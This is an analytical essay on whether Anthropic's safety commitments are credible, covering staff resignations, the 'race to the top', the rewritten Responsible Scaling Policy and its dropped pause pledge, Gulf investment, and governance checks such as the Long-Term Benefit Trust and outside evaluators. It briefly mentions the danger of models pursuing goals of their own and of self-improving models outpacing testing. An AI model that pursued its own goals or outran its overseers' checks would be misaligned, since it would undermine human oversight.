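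The share sale will eventually provide a better test, because restrictions on selling will end in stages and a researcher who already has enough money to retire gives up less by leaving. If the people who say they came for safety are still there in a few years, the mission will be a more convincing explanation than it is now. Departures would not necessarily count against it, since some people may leave because they are tired.

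### People who left over safety

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and said on X that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, which means he gave them up by leaving. That makes his warning more believable than one from someone with nothing to lose.

It is harder to know what his departure shows about Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who still leads a team there, publicly agreed with him. In *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Davis quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

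Critics can reasonably ask why a company whose own staff believe this is still building more powerful models. Defenders can answer that a company that cared only about appearances would have stopped a team leader from saying it in public. Warnings that AI is powerful may help sell it, but admitting to having no plan for controlling it probably doesn't. The exchange is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates candour, but it gives no reason to think the company will slow down.

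Two departures before Coxon's show that a company can lose staff by standing by its values as well as by failing to. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He described pressure inside the organisation to set aside what mattered most, but gave no examples. Yao Shunyu had left the year before, partly because of Anthropic's hostile language about China.

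A handful of resignations from a company of thousands is too few to show a trend. Outsiders also hear only from people who are free to talk. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and threatened to take away the shares of those who refused. Anthropic never tied such agreements to shares, but it admitted in July 2024 that some severance deals had included them and released the people who had signed.

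### The race to the top

Anthropic hopes that some of its safety decisions will benefit it. It wants to start a "race to the top", in which a company that behaves well gains customers and recruits, and its competitors copy it to avoid falling behind. Amodei said on Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024 that Anthropic wanted to make it worthwhile for every company to be good, rather than to be the one good company.

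The plan requires Anthropic to succeed, because few companies copy one that fails. It is also part of Anthropic's reason for building advanced models. Vox's 2023 profile *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes the company's belief that it couldn't lead on safety through theory and papers alone.

Competitors have copied some of Anthropic's safety decisions. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and within nine months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published broadly similar frameworks. OpenAI restricted Astra in 2026 much as Anthropic had restricted Mythos. But OpenAI and Google didn't adopt Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers, and both accepted military terms that Anthropic had refused. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns investors in its filing that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures,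 which is a more cautious position on the race to the top than its executives take.

The critic replies that a profitable decision isn't a sacrifice, so Anthropic can't claim credit both for giving up money and for proving that safety is profitable. Competitors would be unlikely to rush to copy a decision that lost money.

Anthropic and the critic can both be right, because they are answering different questions. Anthropic wants to change how companies behave, and a good safeguard protects the public equally well whether a company installs it out of principle or to win customers. The critic wants to know what kind of company Anthropic is, and a safeguard that every selfish company would install is no evidence of that. The more the race to the top succeeds, the less people can learn about a company's motives from the safeguards it adopts.

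Being the first company to adopt a safety measure may still be evidence of commitment, even if the measure later makes a profit for everyone who adopts it. Suppose a measure costs $60 million and has a 40% chance of earning $100 million in new business. It would lose $20 million on average, so an opportunist wouldn't try it. A committed company that would pay $30 million for the safety itself would go ahead. If the measure then earns the $100 million, opportunists can see that it works and copy it.

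This defence works only if the reward was uncertain at the time. That was true of the delay in 2022, when nobody knew what caution was worth to a chatbot company. The defence is weaker for the promise about advertising, since Anthropic could see from the start that its paying customers would like that promise.

The race to the top also gives companies a weaker incentive to prevent catastrophes, because customers reward what protects them, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought anything from Anthropic. A competitor therefore has good reason to copy Claude's resistance to prompt injection, but much less reason to copy a filter that frustrates biologists and mainly protects people who aren't customers. Regulation could strengthen this incentive, and so could employees, who are often more worried about catastrophe than their customers are.

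### Staff as a check on the company

Anthropic advertises itself as careful, and the public has few ways to check. Its researchers can compare the claim with what happens at work. They know whether a test was rushed, and they can leave if they don't like what they see. Good researchers are scarce, so losing them harms the company, and some would take their knowledge to a competitor.

The risk of losing researchers can restrain even an opportunistic company. Suppose dropping a safeguard would bring in $200 million, but 40 researchers would resign over it, each costing the company $10 million in lost work and recruitment. The company would lose $400 million to gain $200 million, so it would keep the safeguard whatever its executives believed. Outsiders would learn little about the executives from this decision, but they could rely on the safeguard for as long as the researchers cared about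 it.

Recruiting people through a reputation for safety is a commercial benefit, as the critic says, but it also gives employees who joined because of the company's principles a reason to punish it if it abandons those principles. Viewers of a successful advertisement have much less power over a company, because most of them would never know that anything had changed.

Staff can enforce a promise only if they can tell when the company has broken it. According to itbb, one longtime critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy "binds them to a mast", so they evidently took it seriously. But the Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* criticizes Anthropic for never setting out clearly how it would decide to stop building more powerful models. Without a clear line, each employee has to decide alone whether the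 latest compromise is worth resigning over, and can always easily put off resigning until the next one.

Employees may also want the wrong thing. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly the whole staff threatened to leave unless he came back, and the board gave way within days. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and depended on the company surviving. Whatever the merits of the dismissal, employees used their power to overrule the people whose job was to restrain the company. Anthropic's employees now have much more money at stake than OpenAI's did.

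Resigning can also weaken the check. When the most worried people leave, those who remain are on average less worried, so they resist the next compromise less. OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in 2024, and its products and revenue kept growing.

Anthropic may also come to need its employees less. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Mint, and the company tells investors that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research. For now, this makes each remaining researcher more productive and their departure probably more damaging. If Claude eventually does most of the research on its own, a threat to resign will have much less influence on the company.

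## Promises dropped, money accepted and commitments that bind

Anthropic's defenders chose which decisions to cite, and almost any company looks principled if you count only the times it turned down money. A fuller list would also include Anthropic's decisions to seek investment from Gulf monarchies in 2025 and to give up its best-known safety promise in February 2026.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made the pledge in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023. If a model could, for example, seriously help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to meet a set standard for protecting it against misuse and theft. If the company couldn't meet the standard in time, it would stop developing and releasing models until it could. It called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing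 catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the pledge always had an exception. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

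Anthropic put that exception in a footnote, and many readers thought the pledge was unconditional. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, admitted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this impression. Some of its employees had used the same phrase.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists smaller retreats. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first had to meet its third-level security standard, it decided that the standard didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee determined to steal a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this and that attackers were more likely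 to get round the safeguards from outside. That may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet.

### A conditional promise to delay

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic promises delays only for "highly capable" models, which it defined as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. For those models, the company will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations.

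The first is when Anthropic is well ahead. Anthropic needs "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", and the promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when its competitors are careful. Anthropic needs strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then wait until its own safeguards were as good as theirs.

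Neither situation covers a close race against a careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, a careful competitor is one month behind and a careless one is two months behind. Anthropic has no significant lead and not all its competitors are careful, so it has not promised to delay. The second condition, that all competitors are careful, would be hard to meet even in a fairly responsible industry. If each of four competitors had an independent 70% chance of proving that it was careful, there would be only a 24% chance that all four did.

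Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions hold. In April 2026, five days before it announced Mythos, it clarified that it could pause in other situations too. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, which commits it to very little.

In the July version, Anthropic also specified that it wouldn't count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research twice as fast but the research had become twice as hard. It reasoned that overall progress would then probably continue at the same pace. But the same threshold triggers the promised delays, so this interpretation also reduces the number of cases in which Anthropic would have to wait.

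### Why Anthropic rewrote it

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had found the danger thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had also done less about AI safety than it had hoped. And some of the strictest safeguards were more than any company could provide alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest level of protection against theft as "currently not possible".

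Anthropic's main argument was that if one company paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later warmed to it. They think a company should be honest about what it won't do, and note that a strict promise gives the company a reason to deny that its models have become dangerous. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish safety goals, grade itself against them, and report on its models' risks every three to six months. But it can miss those goals without breaking a promise, and Williams and Freund object that it is still largely "grading its own homework".

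The timing is harder to defend than the reasoning. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) stated that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to argue that it had reduced the danger of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one and dropped the requirement. However, Anthropic had already published a report on much the same danger for Opus 4.6, and it said openly that it was changing the policy before reaching the higher levels.

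This promise had never stopped a release, so it hadn't cost Anthropic any revenue, and Anthropic withdrew it as it was about to become harder to keep. If we guess that 50 of 100 companies committed to safety would have done the same, and 80 of 100 opportunistic companies, then a reader's confidence that Anthropic is committed to safety should fall from 50% to 38%.

### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators" and that he wasn't thrilled about it. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

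Amodei thought the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the front of AI would be substantially harder without it. He distinguished taking this money from building large data centres in the Gulf, which he still opposed because it would give authoritarian governments control over a critical part of AI. He also acknowledged that investors can gain influence just by raising the possibility of investing more, and he expected people to accuse the company of hypocrisy.

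The decision was a change for Anthropic. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in the company, the press reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund then joined the $13 billion funding round that Anthropic announced on 2 September 2025, two days before it banned Chinese-controlled customers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, helped lead the $30 billion round in February 2026. Neither announcement included the size of the Gulf investors' shares.

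A minority investor gets a share of the profits but no special access to Claude, so Anthropic could take Qatari money and refuse Chinese customers without breaking its own rule. Still, the two decisions show when it was willing to give up money over its objection to authoritarian governments. It turned away Chinese customers, whose capacity it could resell, probably at little loss, but accepted Gulf capital, which it couldn't easily replace.

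The message is unusually good evidence of what Amodei thought, because he wrote it for colleagues, not the public. He took the objection seriously and overruled it. A cynic might reply that he needed to keep the staff who would object, and that he knew such messages leak. If 60 of 100 committed companies and 90 of 100 opportunistic ones would have sought the money, a reader who was 50% confident in Anthropic's commitment would drop to 40%. Applying that reduction in full on top of the one for the RSP would partly double-count, because Amodei relied both times on the argument that Anthropic has to stay at the front to do any good.

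### Slowing down only if everyone does

By autumn 2026 Anthropic was calling for a slowdown. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", Moran reports.

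Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. Mowshowitz found the same distinction in the S-1, where the company accepts evaluators but treats slowing down as something the whole industry has to do. In his reading, the core of the filing's business plan is self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic says it will lose to its competitors if it doesn't achieve this. According to CBS News, it also warns investors that if models improve themselves, it may not have enough time to test and safeguard each new one. The company therefore told investors that a slowdown could make AI safer, but that its business depends on speed and it won't slow down alone.

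Amodei seemed to go further on the day the shares began trading. "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems," he said in the statement quoted by Hindustan Times, and he attached no condition about competitors. If he meant it literally, he promised more than the RSP does. But he didn't say how confident in safety Anthropic would need to be before going ahead, so nobody could show that it had released a model too early.

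Anthropic had already written in June that it would pause if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. In Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a software engineer who had recommended Claude to others called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one competitor would always refuse.

### The promises it could afford

Tech Trenches compares the history of the pause pledge with Anthropic's valuation. The pledge was in place when the company was worth about $4 billion and still in place at $183 billion, but it was gone at $380 billion. The company filed to sell shares soon after investors had valued it at $965 billion. Tech Trenches doesn't claim that money caused the change, and it accepts the logic of Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who said that promises to act alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".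 Its concern is that the most cautious company in the industry could drop its most important promise without anyone having to lie, because it had a sound reason to do so once the promise became a disadvantage.

The valuations prove little, since Anthropic's valuation was rising throughout and any change of course would have followed an increase. The losses Anthropic risked by keeping each promise are better evidence for his title. The ban on Chinese-controlled customers and the promise not to carry advertising each put only a small share of revenue at risk, even on fairly generous assumptions. Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading companies by pausing, and Amodei feared the same if he refused Gulf money. Anthropic kept the first two commitments but changed course on pausing and Gulf money, where it had more to lose.

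The Pentagon dispute is hard to reconcile with this theory. Anthropic refused the department's terms two days after dropping the pause pledge, when it already faced threats of serious punishment, and kept refusing once its executives thought billions of dollars were at risk. The theory still fits if "afford" covers anything that didn't threaten the company's position among the leading AI companies, but that version is close to what Anthropic says about itself.

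Anthropic replies that if one company holds back, less careful ones will take the lead. This could well be true. If its competitors are two months behind, a year's pause by Anthropic would delay the most advanced AI by about two months, and other companies would decide how carefully to build it during the remaining ten. But the argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever replaces it, which the critic doubts. An opportunist could also use the same argument to excuse almost anything that kept the company competitive.

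There is some evidence that acting alone is less hopeless than the reply suggests. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026 without waiting for anyone else and kept its lead, and OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement in September. But delaying a general release by a few weeks is much easier than halting development indefinitely. Williams and Freund point out that a real pause might also persuade governments that the danger was serious. They add that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should push harder for regulation than it had by early 2026.

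### What an enforceable commitment adds

A company that has given up money can still change its mind later. The highest estimate of the profit Anthropic lost in a year by banning Chinese-controlled customers is $250 million. Suppose skipping a safeguard will one day be worth $20 billion to Anthropic. An opportunistic company that foresaw this would give up $250 million beforehand to look trustworthy.

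Now suppose the company instead gives an independent body the power to block a release, and this body would stop an opportunist half the time. If a block costs either type of company $20 billion, the opportunist loses $10 billion on average. A committed company would have kept the safeguard anyway, so it loses only when the body blocks a safe release by mistake. If that happens 5% of the time, its average loss is $1 billion. The gap between the two types is now $9 billion, although neither has paid anything yet.

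Outsiders would benefit even if they learned nothing about the company's motives, because they could rely on the independent body after the founders had left or changed their minds. But the arrangement has to hold even when the company wants to escape it, and whether it does depends on who can enforce it and who can change it.

| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Likely cost of breaking it |
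|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | The board; staff can report breaches | The board, after consulting the Trust | Criticism and perhaps resignations |
| Public benefit status | Shareholders with a minimum stake | The board and a majority of shareholder votes | A lawsuit the directors would probably win |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, by replacing directors | The founders and employees together can overrule it | A public fight over control |
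| Founders' controlling share | Nobody, since it imposes no duty to be cautious | It lapses once enough founders leave | Nothing |
| Outside evaluators | The evaluators, if they are free to publish | Anthropic, unless a contract or law prevents it | Publicity when they object or leave |
| Statements in the prospectus | Investors and the securities regulator | Nobody, once investors have bought on them | Damages if investors lose money |

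### Shareholders, founders and the Trust

Going public made Anthropic's public benefit duty easier to enforce. Delaware law lets shareholders sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit if together they own at least 2% of the shares. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, that stake was worth about $19 billion. In a listed company, owning $2 million worth of shares is also enough, so a campaign group could now qualify by buying about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83.

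Such a lawsuit would probably lose. The directors need only show that they made an informed decision, had no conflicting interest and did something a sensible person could approve. A court would defer to their decision to release a model as readily as to a decision to delay one. People who own no shares can't sue under this law.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger check. Anthropic created it in 2023, and it now elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. It should have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, so the people choosing most of the board don't profit from model sales. The Trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but it can replace directors until the board is willing to dismiss him. Since April 2026, it has also been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and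 approve the reviewers.

Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not a safety body, and points out that the founders and employees can together overrule it. The employees vote through a special class of shares, allotted almost entirely by how much stock each has pledged to charity. Those who have pledged the most therefore have more say, but their charities also benefit when the share price rises.

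No public record shows the Trust overruling Anthropic's executives. Under the RSP, the board consults the Trust on changes to the policy but doesn't need its consent. If the board followed those rules in February, the trustees either accepted the end of the pause pledge or objected privately without preventing it.

Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024) reports that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. He may have meant only that Anthropic's directors, unlike OpenAI's, also have duties to shareholders. But the more confident investors are that the board won't suddenly act against their interests, the less the public can count on it to do so in an emergency.

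Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which Anthropic can't dilute by issuing more stock. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven decides how to use those votes. Four people can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined. The arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who might demand faster releases, but it doesn't stop the founders from demanding them.

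The founders also have a lot of money at stake. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each held between 241 million and 245 million shares at the end of September, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If a long pause cut the share price by a fifth, each would lose around $4 billion on paper. Most of that loss would come out of money they have pledged to give away, so a founder who means to keep the pledge has less to lose personally.

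When most of the founders have gone, their controlling share will disappear. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take it over. The Trust would matter much more then, because the founders could no longer help to overrule it. For now, Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's usual rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors.

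### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators could address the selection problem. The public sees the sacrifices Anthropic chooses to mention, while an evaluator working inside the company might also see a rushed test or a safeguard that managers removed to meet a deadline. If evaluators chose which decisions to examine and published what they found, four sacrifices they reported would be much more convincing than four reported by Anthropic.

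The value of outside reviewers depends on terms that a company can easily weaken. Reviewers need access to unreleased models and internal records, freedom to publish criticism without approval, and income that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. The RSP's rules for outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports meet some of these conditions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish concerns about its conduct as long as they don't disclose confidential information. But the rules require a review only when the Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

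Reviewers under the RSP can't block a release either, so the penalty for ignoring them is bad publicity, which might still restrain the company. If it sent evaluators away shortly before a major launch, customers and regulators would want to know why. An opportunistic company could avoid those questions by gradually reducing evaluators' access, and the public might never notice. A contract that let evaluators announce any loss of access would make this harder, and a law requiring their presence would make it even harder.

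### What investors can enforce

The penalties for misleading investors are much larger, but they apply to a narrow set of promises. If the prospectus contained an important false statement, people who bought shares in the offering could sue to recover their losses, measured from the price they paid, capped at the offer price of $83. If the false statement caused the shares to fall to $60, they could recover as much as $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion across the 980 million shares in the main offering. While the shares stay above $83, a lawsuit would recover little or nothing.

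Dropping a safeguard might also raise the share price, at least for a while. In that case, people outside the company would bear the extra risk, and investors would have no loss to sue over. Anthropic has also promised investors little that a court could enforce. It warned them, according to Yeni Şafak, that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained companies, but the warning doesn't oblige it to keep the precautions.

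California law also requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. It meets the requirement with a separate document, so the RSP itself remains voluntary.

Before investors bought shares, Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. The founders can also outvote those investors. If Anthropic releases a model it believes to be unsafe, it therefore can't easily claim that its shareholders forced it to.
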